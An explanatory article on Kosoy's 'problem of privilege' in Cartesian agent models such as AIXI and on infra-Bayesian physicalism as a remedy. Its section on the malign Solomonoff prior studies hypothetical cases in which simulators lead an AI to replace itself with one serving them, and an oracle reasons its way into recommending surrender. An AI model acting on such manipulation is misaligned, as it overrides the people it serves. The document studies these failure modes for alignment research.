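# The problem of privilege: Vanessa Kosoy's objection to observation-based agents and the case for infra-Bayesian physicalism

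## Agents that know the world only through their observations

The problem of privilege is an objection to the standard mathematical models of an ideal reasoning agent. These models describe the world only through the agent's own actions and observations. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, argues that this gives the observer a special place that physics does not, and that the agent therefore takes some very strange hypotheses seriously.

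Kosoy and Alexander Appel published the objection on 30 November 2021, along with a proposed replacement for the models, infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP). Daniel Filan's April 2022 interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, episode 14 of the podcast AXRP, is an easier introduction to both. The name "problem of privilege" came later. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel wrote of a bias that privileges the observer, and in a 2023 research agenda Kosoy used the heading "Cartesian privilege". The current name was in use by April 2025, and by then solving the problem was considered the main motive for developing IBP.

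### Two channels and a prior

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, usually models an agent as something that receives observations and produces actions. A robot's observations might be the pixel values from its camera, and its actions the signals to its motors. The "environment" is a rule that takes the history of actions and observations and returns the next observation, or the probabilities of the possible next ones. As Kosoy told Filan (2021), this model doesn't include a physical world. Such an agent is called Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter were separate substances.

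Before it has seen anything, such an agent needs some opinion about which rule it is facing. The usual way to supply one goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1964, and Soares (2015) describes it compactly in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. Every computable rule counts as a possible environment. A rule's description complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that states the rule in some fixed programming language. The Solomonoff prior gives the rule a weight of about 2^-K, so each extra bit halves the weight. The reasoning combines Occam's razor with counting. There are 2^N strings of N bits, so there are more long explanations than short ones, and each long one can get only a smaller share of the weight.

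Suppose a one-pixel camera has so far shown black, white, black, white. One rule that fits is that the pixel alternates forever, and another is that it alternates for 1,000 frames and then stays white. The program for the second rule has to contain the number 1,000, which takes about ten bits, so suppose the first program is 20 bits long and the second 30. The odds are then 2^-20 to 2^-30, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the first rule. Seeing 1,000 alternating frames doesn't change those odds, because both rules predict them equally well. At frame 1,001, the first rule predicts black and the second predicts white. If the frame is white, the first rule is ruled out and the second remains, however unlikely it was at the start.

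Solomonoff induction applies this procedure to all programs at once. After each observation, the reasoner discards every program that predicted it wrongly, then predicts the next observation using the weights of those that remain. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the data come from any computable probability distribution, the predictions converge to the true probabilities. Nobody can run the procedure, because it involves every program, but it is hard to improve on as an ideal.

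Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, adds action. One part of each observation is now a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the programs in the prior take the agent's actions as input. In Soares's simplified statement, AIXI looks ahead a fixed number of turns, goes through every possible sequence of actions of that length, and works out the reward it expects from each, with the surviving programs weighted as before. It performs the first action of the best sequence and repeats the exercise on the next turn. Shane Legg and Hutter later turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence for any agent A:

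score(A) = Σ 2^-K(M) · R(A, M)

Here the sum runs over environments M, and R(A, M) is the total reward that A collects in M. AIXI has the highest possible score, but Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an actual AIXI would compute forever and never act.

Kosoy's objection starts from the fact that AIXI's prior beliefs depend entirely on K, the length of a program that outputs *observations*.

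### Why the laws of physics are not a hypothesis

Physicists also use Occam's razor, but they apply it to the equations for a theory's basic quantities, such as fields, particles or strings. The theory, as Kosoy put it to Filan, "is not phrased in terms of what my eyes are going to see" after a small turn of the head. AIXI can't use such a theory as a hypothesis, because its hypotheses must be rules that take in actions and output observations, and quantum field theory on its own doesn't specify which pixels an agent will observe.

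To get pixels, a program has to do a good deal more than evolve the fields. It must find the robot's camera somewhere in the state of the universe and convert the field values there into the numbers that the camera reports. It also has to work in the other direction, taking the signal that the agent sends out and altering the physical state at the motors to match. These extra instructions are the bridge rule. They add to the length of the program, so that, roughly,

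K(hypothesis) = K(physics) + K(bridge rule)

If the physics took 1,000 bits to describe and the bridge rule took 2,000 (both numbers are invented), the combined hypothesis would have a weight of 2^-3000, where a physicist might have expected 2^-1000. Kosoy expects the bridge rule to be much longer than the physics, and calls the translation from quantum fields to camera "monstrous".

AIXI can still model the physical world. A commenter on Bensinger (2013), *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, pointed out that if S(t) is the state of the universe at time t, AIXI can look for a function f that locates the machine it runs on and reads off the input bits, and then predict f(S(t)). The function f is the bridge rule, and AIXI can find it without anyone having to specify it. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Kosoy's objection that the agent measures simplicity in terms of its own observations.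 If those come from a camera, changes to the world that are easy to describe in pixels count as simple, however bizarre they are as physics.

Rob Bensinger's essay uses a toy case to show how complexity can move from a hypothesis's physics into its bridge rule. An agent, Cai, believes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid. Every tile is white, black or gray, but Cai experiences only patches of cyan, yellow and magenta, which it takes to come from its four neighbours. Under one hypothesis, the bridge rule is simple (black looks cyan, white looks yellow, gray looks magenta), but the physics has a couple of laws that each need an exception. Under the other, the physics is a single law, that adjacent gray and white tiles swap shades, but the bridge rule is more complicated because a gray tile to the north looks cyan, as a black tile would. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has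 seen so far, but they predict different observations next.

A reasoner can shift complexity between its physical hypotheses and its bridge hypotheses, and Bensinger thinks it can go badly wrong in either direction. If bridge rules can be arbitrarily complex, the reasoner may conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with each atom separately wired to some rich experience. If they must be very simple, it concludes that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states. AIXI adds the lengths of the two hypotheses together and penalizes each bit equally. In a follow-up, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger worried that any fixed line between physical and bridge hypotheses might put the wrong penalty on one of them. But some bridge seems unavoidable, because a model made of atoms and a stream of colours are different types of thing, and a reasoner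 needs some way to compare them to test the model.

### Naturalized induction before 2021

Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent that is part of the physical world should form beliefs about that world, including itself. Kosoy credits the name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Kosoy was a research associate at the time of the 2022 interview. Bensinger's essays on the problem are write-ups of notes by Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI.

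This group at first worried more about death than about complexity. A Solomonoff reasoner considers only programs that print digits, and its own destruction is not a string of digits. Bensinger therefore doubted that even a computable approximation of AIXI could consider the hypothesis that a certain laptop *is* its mind and that dropping an anvil on the laptop would end it. One reader objected that an agent with a good enough model of the world could infer that some actions permanently cut off its rewards, and that plenty of people believe in immaterial souls without dropping anvils on their heads. Bensinger worried that an agent's delusion about itself would distort its other beliefs in ways that are hard to predict, but neither he nor the reader had a proof.

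Soares's 2015 report is the most careful statement from this period, and *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, puts the topic first on MIRI's list of problems in designing reliable agents. Soares wanted a successor to Solomonoff's set-up and identified three open questions. Nobody could say which environments to include, since most programs do not contain the agent and "contain" has no agreed definition. Nobody knew how to score an agent whose internals the environment can change. And it was unclear what a simplicity prior over possible realities, rather than possible data streams, would look like. Kosoy's objection concerns the third question most directly.

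Soares shows that limiting which programs the reasoner considers does not help. If it considers only programs below a certain length that run for at most t steps per turn, working through all of them takes it more than t steps per turn. The world that contains the reasoner therefore also takes more than t steps per turn, so it is not among those programs, and the reasoner gives probability zero to its own existence. Any agent inside the world has to reason about a world too big for it to simulate.

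Soares also describes a game in which a box holds ten prizes. The agent may take one, or it may crack the box open and take them all, but cracking it requires a very heavy computation, and a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent runs hot. The Cartesian picture cannot express this game, because in the Legg–Hutter measure thinking has no side effects. A reader called benjyhirsch asked why one could not give the computer heat sensors and let it learn the pattern from its observations. Soares, posting as So8res (2015) in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models*, the report's forum announcement, conceded that a high-scoring agent might cope with such a channel. But the score gives no reason to expect that it would, and the best-known computable version of AIXI almost certainly would fail, because it cannot consider thinking less for a few turns.

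Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already tried to remove the boundary altogether. They presented their theory in 2012 at a conference on artificial general intelligence, where, Muehlhauser (2013) notes in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, the pair won an award for best idea. They thought the usual framework "reminiscent of dualism" and wanted an agent that its environment not only modifies but computes. Their final definition has no symbol for an action or an observation:

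V(π₍<t₎) = Σ ρ(π_t | π₍<t₎) · [γ_t · u(π₍1:t₎) + V(π₍1:t₎)]

Here π_t is the string of bits that makes up the agent at time t, and the sum runs over all the strings it might be. The function u gives the value of the history so far, γ_t discounts the future, and ρ is the probability that the environment turns the agent into π_t next. The designers choose the first string, which can't exceed a maximum length, and the environment determines every string after that. In one illustration, the agent is a patch of cells in a cellular automaton, and it scores 1 for every step on which a pattern called its "heart" survives the debris flying in from outside.

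Yudkowsky still found this "basically Cartesian", because Orseau and Ring picture the environment as a machine with a special tape for the agent. Joshua Fox replied that the tape is a visual aid with no role in the theory, and the paper supports him, since the environment uses that tape like any other stretch of memory. Soares made a more fundamental criticism. The definition takes ρ as given, and ρ already contains everything one believes about the world, so a theory that starts from it does little to explain how to arrive at beliefs. Orseau and Ring noticed that their framework lets one ask which environments would most probably have produced a given agent, a question that makes no sense for AIXI, but they left it unanswered. In 2022 Kosoy judged that the attempt had problems, that its inventors had not followed up on it much, and that it "did not really take off".

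Another attempt, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014), went for the prior itself. Its hypotheses are about the history of the universe and not about a stream of observations. The designer supplies a rough "innate model" of the world with the agent in it, and a hypothesis H of L bits gets the weight

2^-L · (1 − e^(−t(H)/t))

where t(H) is how long H stays consistent with the innate model and t sets how long the designer expects that model to hold. A hypothesis that contradicts the model immediately gets almost nothing. One that agrees with it for much longer than t gets nearly the full Solomonoff weight. The agent is now a mechanism inside the world, but only because somebody has told it roughly where to look, and the answers depend on what they told it.

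By the end of the decade, the problem had become part of a larger one. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) surveyed the obstacles facing agents that must "reason about themselves as just another physical system", including how they make decisions and plans.

The idea closest to Kosoy and Appel's eventual answer appeared in the comments under Bensinger's 2013 essay. A reader called cousin_it described an agent that knows its own source code and has a prior over whole world-programs, which don't mark a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. The agent tries to prove statements of the form "if my program maps these inputs to those outputs, the world goes like this". In doing so, it would find the transistors that run it, and perhaps several copies of itself. The drawback, which cousin_it admitted, was that the agent's goals would have to refer to the bottom level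 of reality, and nobody knows what a paperclip looks like at that level. In 2022 Kosoy described much the same search to Filan as the key idea of IBP. The agent looks through a hypothetical universe for places where its own code is running, and it should expect to see whatever inputs the code receives there.

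## How privileging observations distorts belief

### A towel over the camera

Kosoy gave Filan an example of what goes wrong in a Cartesian agent. In it, an AI has watched the world through its camera for a year and has found a good hypothesis that combines the right physics with the right bridge rule. Then someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. The agent has to consider a second hypothesis, in which ordinary physics holds until every pixel is black, and then the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes.

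A physicist would dismiss this at once, because the camera is only one of a great many arrangements of atoms. A law of nature that depended on it would have to specify, in terms of particles or fields, which atoms make up the camera and which of their states count as "black". If that takes 5,000 bits, the exception gets a weight of 2^-5000 relative to ordinary physics.

AIXI's hypotheses, however, are programs that output pixels. The program for ordinary physics already holds the computed frame in memory as a list of numbers. The exception needs one instruction to check whether those numbers are all zero and another to overwrite a constant. Filan remarked that the new value might even be a simpler number than the real one, and so take fewer bits to write down. If the additions come to 20 bits (an invented figure, like the 5,000), the odds against the exception are 2^20 to 1, or about a million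 to one.

As with the alternating pixel, the year of observations doesn't change these odds, because both programs predicted the observations equally well. The physicist has no evidence against the exception either, but has a prior that makes it vastly less likely.

AIXI maximizes expected reward, so the harm that odds of one in a million can do depends on the stakes. Suppose the agent expects one unit of reward per step for the next ten million steps, and the exception implies that it will get nothing after a black frame. The expected loss from the towel is then about ten units, so the agent would give up ten steps' worth of reward to keep its camera uncovered, which is odd but hardly disastrous.

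But one can write many such exceptions, with different constants, values and laws. If there are a thousand of them at 20 bits each, their combined weight is about one in a thousand. If they were all bad for the agent, it would give up nearly ten thousand steps of reward to avoid the towel, though some would presumably be good for it and offset part of this. The exceptions can also have different triggers. If the towel turns out to be harmless, that rules out the exceptions triggered by the first black frame, but not those triggered by the second or by an hour of darkness.

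Triggers with short descriptions eventually run out, because k bits can pick out only about 2^k different events. But they run out slowly. Picking out a frame by its number takes little more than the logarithm of that number, so even the ten-millionth frame takes only about 24 bits plus some overhead. Kosoy and Appel concluded in 2021 that AIXI-like agents would have "high uncertainty" about what follows an event that is simple to observe. Counting bits supports the weaker conclusion that the agent is far more uncertain than a physicist would be, especially at moments that are easy to describe in pixels. Nobody has worked out how uncertain it is, which depends on the number and direction of the exceptions.

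### Whether the bridge rule is only a fixed cost

In the invented figures used earlier, the bridge rule makes up 2,000 of the true hypothesis's 3,000 bits. Kosoy takes this as a sign that something went wrong at the start, since it's doubtful that a bias towards simple hypotheses helps if the true one isn't simple. Kosoy and Appel add that a bridge rule for a robot is about as long as one for a random clump of dust in outer space. So before the agent sees any data, it considers itself about as likely to be the dust as the robot.

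The obvious defence is that the length of the bridge rule counts against a hypothesis only once. Compare the 3,000-bit hypothesis with a reasoner who treats every incoming bit as a coin toss. The reasoner's probability for the data halves with each bit. If the long hypothesis predicts those bits correctly, it catches up after 3,000 bits and leads by a factor of 2^100 after 3,100. A camera that supplies a million predictable bits a second provides that many in a few milliseconds. More generally, Solomonoff induction's total prediction error, compared with any computable predictor, is at most proportional to that predictor's length. Kosoy and Appel raise this defence and grant that a kilobyte's worth of mistakes may not sound like much.

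Their first answer is that practical algorithms can take much longer to learn something than the length of its description suggests. For example, an agent might have to guess a password of n binary digits and get a reward only if the whole password is right. The password takes n bits to describe, but each wrong guess eliminates just one of the 2^n possibilities, so the learning time grows as 2^n. Twenty digits can take about a million guesses, and forty can take about a trillion. This shows that a short description doesn't guarantee fast learning, but finding a bridge rule may not be like guessing a password. The agent learns almost nothing from a wrong password, whereas it can test every candidate bridge rule at once against a single camera frame.

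They also appeal to a result by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy about Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. The setting is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Kosoy and Appel write that the time needed to reach a given regret bound grows as the square of the entropy, a measure of the agent's initial uncertainty. Russo and Van Roy's bound is

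regret after T rounds ≤ √(½ · A · H · T)

where A is the number of machines and H is the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about *which machine is best*. Dividing by T shows that getting the average regret per round below ε takes about A·H/(2ε²) rounds. That is proportional to the entropy, not to its square. Nor does H measure the length of the whole hypothesis. It can't exceed the logarithm of A, and bits of a bridge rule that make no difference to which action is best don't enter into it. So this example doesn't support the claim that long hypotheses are disproportionately slow to learn.

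Kosoy and Appel have a better answer. The defence that the bridge rule adds only a fixed number of bits works only against rivals that predict badly. Once the agent has discarded those, a core of hypotheses remains that all fit the data, and the observations that would separate them may arrive slowly or too late. The towel exceptions are in this core. A cautious agent could act only when every hypothesis within some margin of the leader agrees. But if a dangerous hypothesis is 500 bits shorter than the truth, the margin has to cover a factor of 2^500 to include the truth, and with a margin that wide the agent would hardly ever act. The length of the bridge rule therefore matters, even if it is fixed, if some rival can do without the rule.

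### Simulators with a cheaper bridge rule

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described such a rival in 2016, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) develops the argument with examples. Some programs in the prior compute entire universes, including simple ones that contain civilizations. Suppose one of these civilizations wants influence beyond its own universe and works out that an AI elsewhere is using a Solomonoff prior to make important decisions. The civilization simulates what that AI sees and writes the result somewhere conspicuous. Kosoy suggests its equivalent of electron spins, which are much easier to specify in basic physical terms than the pixels of a camera. The program "compute that universe and read those spins" then outputs exactly what the AI observes and has a short bridge rule.

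Kosoy told Filan that the simulation hypothesis might take a hundred fewer bits to describe than the true one, which would make it 2^100 (about 10^30) times as likely. A towel exception always makes a hypothesis longer than the true one it modifies, but the simulation hypothesis is shorter, so the AI becomes practically certain of it.

Up to this point the AI's predictions are all correct, but the simulators decide what happens next. In Kosoy's example, they arrange for something wonderful to happen in the simulation if the AI replaces itself with a different AI, and something horrible if it doesn't. The AI replaces itself and nothing wonderful happens, which refutes the hypothesis, but by then the new AI is running and serves the simulators. In a variant Filan mentioned, the AI expects a disaster if it ever departs from a fixed policy, so it never departs from it and never finds out that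 the hypothesis is false.

One objection is that the simulators can't know enough to do this. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that nobody in a computable universe can run the Solomonoff prior, so nobody there can simulate someone who is running it. The simulators have to look for AIs that use some practical substitute. But whoever builds one wants answers in reasonable time and will favour fast programs. A program that has to simulate a whole universe, including irrelevant galaxies, before it outputs a single pixel is extremely slow. So although the simulators could influence the ideal prior, they would have little influence over the priors that people use.

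A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require an exact simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom the government will trust without simulating it exactly. That seems right, but nostalgebraist answered that small departures from an ideal model sometimes change the result completely. A model of a wing that leaves out the very thin layer of air clinging to it gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. It is still an open question whether computability matters in this way.

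Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the Solomonoff prior is a distraction. Suppose humanity must decide whether to fight some aliens or give in to their demands, and asks an honest oracle, an AI that only answers questions, which choice the president will approve of ten years later. The oracle reasons that simulations of an oracle at such a moment are easy to run, so there are probably far more of them than real cases, and it is probably in one. It guesses that the simulators' values are closer to the aliens' and that they will show it a contented president if it recommends surrender, so it does.

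Matolcsi finds two mistakes here. First, the oracle's probability of being in a simulation differs from the humans', because a simulator has a reason to simulate an oracle and much less reason to simulate a farmer in a border region. Second, the humans asked for a probability when they should have asked for an expected value. A decision about the aliens matters much more in the real universe than in a simulation that takes little compute, so it makes sense to bet on being in the real universe even if that is unlikely. The second point suggests a remedy that doesn't change the prior. The first is close to Kosoy's complaint, since the oracle goes wrong by reasoning from its special position. But Matolcsi's version of the attack relies on the number of simulations and doesn't need a short bridge rule, so removing bridge rules might not be enough to stop it.

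Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, used to reject Christiano's malign prior argument completely. If the ideal prior gives significant weight to a simulation, Wyeth thought, then we should too, and nobody is being attacked. Conversations with Kosoy and others partly changed this view, as Wyeth (2025) explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Solomonoff induction has no built-in expectation that a predictor runs on a computer in the world it predicts, so it would assign a low probability to being inside a robot. We know that every predictor of our universe is part of our universe, so this low probability is a mistake that someone might exploit.

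Wyeth reduces the dispute to comparing the length of the simulators' laws of physics with the length of the directions to our AI within our universe. The simulators have an advantage because they care only about decision-makers, so their hypothesis doesn't have to rule out dust clouds and the insides of stars. But their universe must be simple and must evolve intelligent life fairly early, because late dates take more bits to specify. Its inhabitants must also care about other universes, have the computing power to simulate them, and perhaps coordinate with other simulators who want something else. Wyeth isn't sure which length is greater, and doubts that the simulators' laws are much shorter.

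Wei Dai, whose reply to an earlier post Wyeth quotes, argues that the simulators don't need a shorter hypothesis. Suppose their universe has the same laws as ours and differs only in its starting conditions. Each simulation then weighs about as much as the original, and a trillion of them together have the same advantage as a hypothesis 40 bits shorter. Wyeth answers that a full hypothesis also has to say *when* the simulators will intervene. As with the towel, a few bits can pick out only so many moments, so an AI that keeps seeing ordinary physics should gradually stop expecting an intervention. But Wei Dai's simulators can abandon a simulation after they have intervened and restart from the latest untouched state, so that the number of simulations never falls. Even on Wyeth's account, the fear could last for many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

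A commenter on Wyeth's post also defended Solomonoff induction by citing the bound on its total prediction error, which still holds for a version with limits on program length and running time. Another replied that a hostile hypothesis can predict perfectly for any length of time, then make its one false prediction when it matters. It can also make false predictions about actions that the AI is unlikely to take, which no observation will ever correct. The bound limits how often the agent is wrong, but a single error can be enough for an attack to succeed. I think this is the part of Christiano's argument most likely to hold up, and it doesn't depend on the figure of a hundred bits, which nobody has backed with a calculation.

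### Theories that explain the agent's existence

Wyeth compares the simulation argument to an argument for God aimed at Cartesian dualists. In that argument, it is unlikely that you would be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe with you in mind. Most people explain their existence by evolution instead, and they count this as a point in evolution's favour. They also use evolution to make predictions, such as Kosoy and Appel's example that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria.

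A Cartesian agent can't reason this way, because every one of its hypotheses already assumes that it exists. Kosoy told Filan that questions about what led to the agent's existence are "just nonsense" in the Cartesian framework. This is a little too strong, because a program that computes the universe from its beginning does represent what happened before the agent, and the agent can learn about evolution from fossils and bacteria like anyone else. A theory in which the robot never appears also does badly, since it includes no camera from which to read the pixels.

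The agent underestimates how strongly its own existence supports one theory over another. Suppose one theory makes the robot's existence almost certain and another gives it a chance of one in 10^30. Someone who treats their own existence as evidence would favour the first theory by 10^30 to one. But the program for the second theory can include an instruction to rerun the universe until a robot appears. The bridge rule already describes the robot, so the instruction might add only 20 bits to the program. The agent would then favour the first theory by at most a million to one, however improbable the robot was.

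### The case for starting from experience

Some physicists and theorists think the first-person starting point is correct. Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, proposes that the foundations of physics should centre on what you should believe you will experience next, rather than on what is true of the world. This proposal has considerable merit, because people can test a theory only through their experiences, and they can't test one that implies nothing about anyone's experiences. On this view, observations are the right thing to define a prior over.

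Marcus Hutter argued in 2010 that a complete theory of everything has to be subjective. Consider a program that writes out all the binary numbers in order. Every finite string appears somewhere in its output, including a full record of everything that any observer will ever see. The program is only a few dozen bits long, so if only the length of the theory counted, it would easily rank above physics. It is useless because it doesn't specify where in the output an observer's record is, and specifying that would take about as many bits as the record itself. Hutter therefore adds the length of these directions to the length of the theory. Counting the bridge rule's length excludes such empty theories in the same way, so anyone who wants to stop counting it needs another way to exclude them.

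I think Hutter's argument answers the objection that the bridge rule adds any complexity at all. It doesn't resolve the example of the towel over the camera, because an agent's hypotheses can specify where its camera is without also treating the moment the camera goes black as a likely time for the laws of physics to change.

Adding a second observer makes the problem clearer. The AI gives odds of a million to one against physics changing when its camera goes dark. The engineer holding the towel gives similar odds against physics changing when the engineer's own eyes close, and almost no credence to the AI's version. They have the same evidence about electromagnetism and reason in the same way, yet they disagree about when the fine-structure constant might change. Robert Aumann proved that two reasoners with the same prior can't disagree if their current opinions are common knowledge between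 them. Kosoy argues that Cartesian agents don't share a prior, because each agent's prior is defined from its own point of view, and that the simulation attack exploits this dependence on point of view.

A committed idealist can reply that the AI and the engineer are each asking about their own next experience, and that they don't disagree about any further fact. This position is consistent, but hard to reconcile with asking the AI for advice. In Matolcsi's story, when the farmer protests at losing his home to the aliens, the oracle tells him that he doesn't exist outside the one sentence it has heard him speak.

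## How infra-Bayesian physicalism locates the agent in the world

Kosoy and Appel keep Occam's razor but apply it to descriptions of the whole world. To connect such a description to what it sees, the agent searches the description for its own running code. IBP defines this search mathematically.

### Sets of probabilities

The theory rests on infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a single probability distribution, while an infra-Bayesian agent has a convex set of them (one that contains every mixture of its members) and judges each option by its worst expected result across the set. Suppose the agent knows only that an event's probability lies between 0.3 and 0.45, which is called Knightian uncertainty. It then values a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens at 30 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't at 55 cents. In an earlier AXRP episode, Kosoy told Filan that the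 aim was to cope with worlds too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe. For example, an infra-Bayesian agent can hypothesize that every even-numbered bit in a stream is 0 without committing to any probabilities for the odd ones. A Bayesian agent has to give the odd bits probabilities too, and if these are wrong, it may never settle on the truth about the even bits. An agent inside a world too big for it to simulate always faces this problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a small working infra-Bayesian agent that beat a Bayesian agent on worst-case performance.

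### Computations and physics in one hypothesis

An IBP hypothesis covers computations as well as physics. The computational part uses Γ, the set of computational universes, each of which assigns an output to every program under consideration. One might give 63 for 7 × 9 and another 42. Nearly all of them assign some wrong outputs, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know which one is right. Even programs that never halt get an output, which does no harm because no observation could contradict it.

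The physical part uses Φ, a set of possible states or whole histories of the universe. Γ is the same for every hypothesis, but each hypothesis has its own Φ, which might consist of arrangements of tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields.

The hypothesis, Θ, is a set of distributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. (For technical reasons, the probabilities in each distribution may add up to less than 1.) The hypothesis has to describe beliefs about y and x jointly because computations and physics are connected. Someone who starts a long calculation on a computer knows neither the answer nor what number the screen will show, but expects them to match.

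IBP uses this connection to define when a universe runs a program. As Kosoy explained to Filan, the universe runs a program to the extent that the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which revised the theory in 2025, points out that 7 × 9 counts as uninstantiated only if nothing physical depends on the answer. That would require that nobody had entered it into a working calculator, worked it out in their head or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

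A subset of Γ, written α, represents this by containing the computational universes that are compatible with the physical facts. The universe has computed 7 × 9 if every member of α gives 63, but not if some members give 16 and others 42.

### The bridge transform

The bridge transform, Br, turns a belief about pairs (y, x) into a belief about triples (y, α, x). A distribution ω over triples belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

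- ω(y, α, x) > 0 only if y ∈ α. In words, the true computational universe must be one of those compatible with the physical facts.
- pr(χ · s∗ω) ∈ Θ for every function s from Γ to Γ. Here s∗ω is ω with each y replaced by s(y), multiplying by χ deletes every triple in which s(y) is not in α, and pr drops α from the triples that remain. In words, if the physical facts are compatible with several computational universes, exchanging one for another must give something that the original hypothesis also allows.

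The simplest case has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and an agent that is completely ignorant of which. There are two physical outcomes, A and B. If the program outputs 0, A has probability 0.9 and B has probability 0.1. If it outputs 1, A has probability 0.2 and B has probability 0.8.

The probability that the universe does not run this program is at most 0.3. One case is that the outcome is A and the program is uninstantiated, so that α contains both outputs. If s changes every output to 0, the probability of this case cannot exceed the 0.9 that the hypothesis allows for A. If s changes every output to 1, the limit is 0.2. Both limits must hold, so the probability is at most 0.2. For B the limits are 0.1 and 0.8, so the probability is at most 0.1. Adding the bounds for A and B gives 0.3.

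This equals one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ:

½(|0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8|) = 0.7

If the distributions didn't overlap, the distance would be 1 and the program would certainly run, whereas if they were identical, the distance would be 0 and the program might not run. The 0.3 is only an upper limit, since Br(Θ) also includes distributions in which the program always runs. This one-sided limit led to the much-disputed monotonicity principle in the 2021 version.

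The same method shows why a single probability distribution doesn't work. Suppose the agent gives each output a probability of exactly ½, and physics doesn't depend on the program. Let p be the probability that the program is uninstantiated, and let a and b be the probabilities that it runs and outputs 0 or 1. Changing every output to 0 gives a + p ≤ ½, and changing every output to 1 gives b + p ≤ ½. Adding these gives a + b + 2p ≤ 1. But a + b + p = 1, so p = 0. The transform therefore implies that the universe runs the program, even though physics doesn't depend on it. Under complete ignorance, each limit is 1 instead of ½, and p can be anything up to 1. Kosoy puts the problem informally: if you already know that 2 + 2 is 4 and ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes.

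Kosoy and Appel defend the definition mainly by pointing to its mathematical properties. Dropping α from the result gives back the original belief. Adding finer physical detail doesn't change which programs run, as long as the detail doesn't depend on any further computation. Kosoy (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, also considers removing some programs from Γ and treating their outputs as part of the physical state. This can make the belief about the other programs vaguer but never more precise. These are sensible requirements, but nobody has shown that only one definition meets them.

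### The red room

The agent's program, G, takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. G can refer to its own source code through quining, a standard programming technique.

In an example Kosoy gave Filan, the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers the computation "G, given a red room as input", which outputs an instruction to raise either the left hand or the right. It then compares the physical world if the output is "left" with the physical world if the output is "right". If the two differ, the universe runs G on that input, which is what seeing a red room means for a physicalist agent.

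Suppose the hypothesis describes a robot that has a 70% chance of entering the red room, and otherwise keeps its arms down. With probability 0.7, the robot raises its left arm if G outputs "left" and its right arm if G outputs "right". With probability 0.3, it raises neither arm, whatever G outputs. The total variation distance between these two distributions is 0.7, so the agent sees the red room with probability at least 0.7. The agent can therefore predict its observations from a description of the physical world, without a rule for translating particles into pixels.

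A hypothesis can also imply that the universe runs G on both a red room and a green one, so that there are two copies of the agent with different experiences. But IBP doesn't count how many copies have had the same experiences, and Kosoy doubts that such a count makes sense. Two servers running the same program in separate rooms look like two copies, and perhaps they still do if they stand side by side. But it's unclear whether one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors runs one copy or two.

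*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the transform to a toy agent that consists of a policy and a memory tape. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy, and quantum mechanics supplies the probabilities for each measurable quantity. The transform then gives the agent's beliefs about which copies of it exist and which observations they have recorded.

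### Comparing policies

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. An IBP agent evaluates a policy by its loss, L(y, α), which depends only on what programs output and which ones the universe runs. This commits IBP to computationalism. A selfish agent cares about the inputs its own program receives, and a paperclip maximizer cares about computations that model a world with paperclips.

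Attaching losses to physical states would require a separate translation for each hypothesis, from, say, quantum fields to paperclips, because each hypothesis has its own Φ. That translation would be another bridge rule, with the same weaknesses. Kosoy and Appel's example is an easily described exception to the laws of physics, in which the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red.

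To compare policies, the agent first applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, drops Φ, and mixes the results using its prior weights. Mixing the hypotheses before the transform can lose information about which programs run. Suppose a physical bit equals a program's output under one hypothesis and is the opposite of that output under another. The universe runs the program in both cases. But if the agent mixed the hypotheses in equal parts before applying the transform, the bit would look like a fair coin toss whatever the output was, and the transform would no longer show that the program runs.

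Call the mixed belief B. For each policy π, the agent keeps the members of B in which G acts as π prescribes and takes the worst expected loss:

loss(π) = max E_ω[L(y, α)], over all ω in B that are consistent with π

The agent chooses the policy with the lowest result. This step also needs Knightian uncertainty, because if B were a single distribution that already predicted the agent's behaviour, nothing would be left to keep for most other policies.

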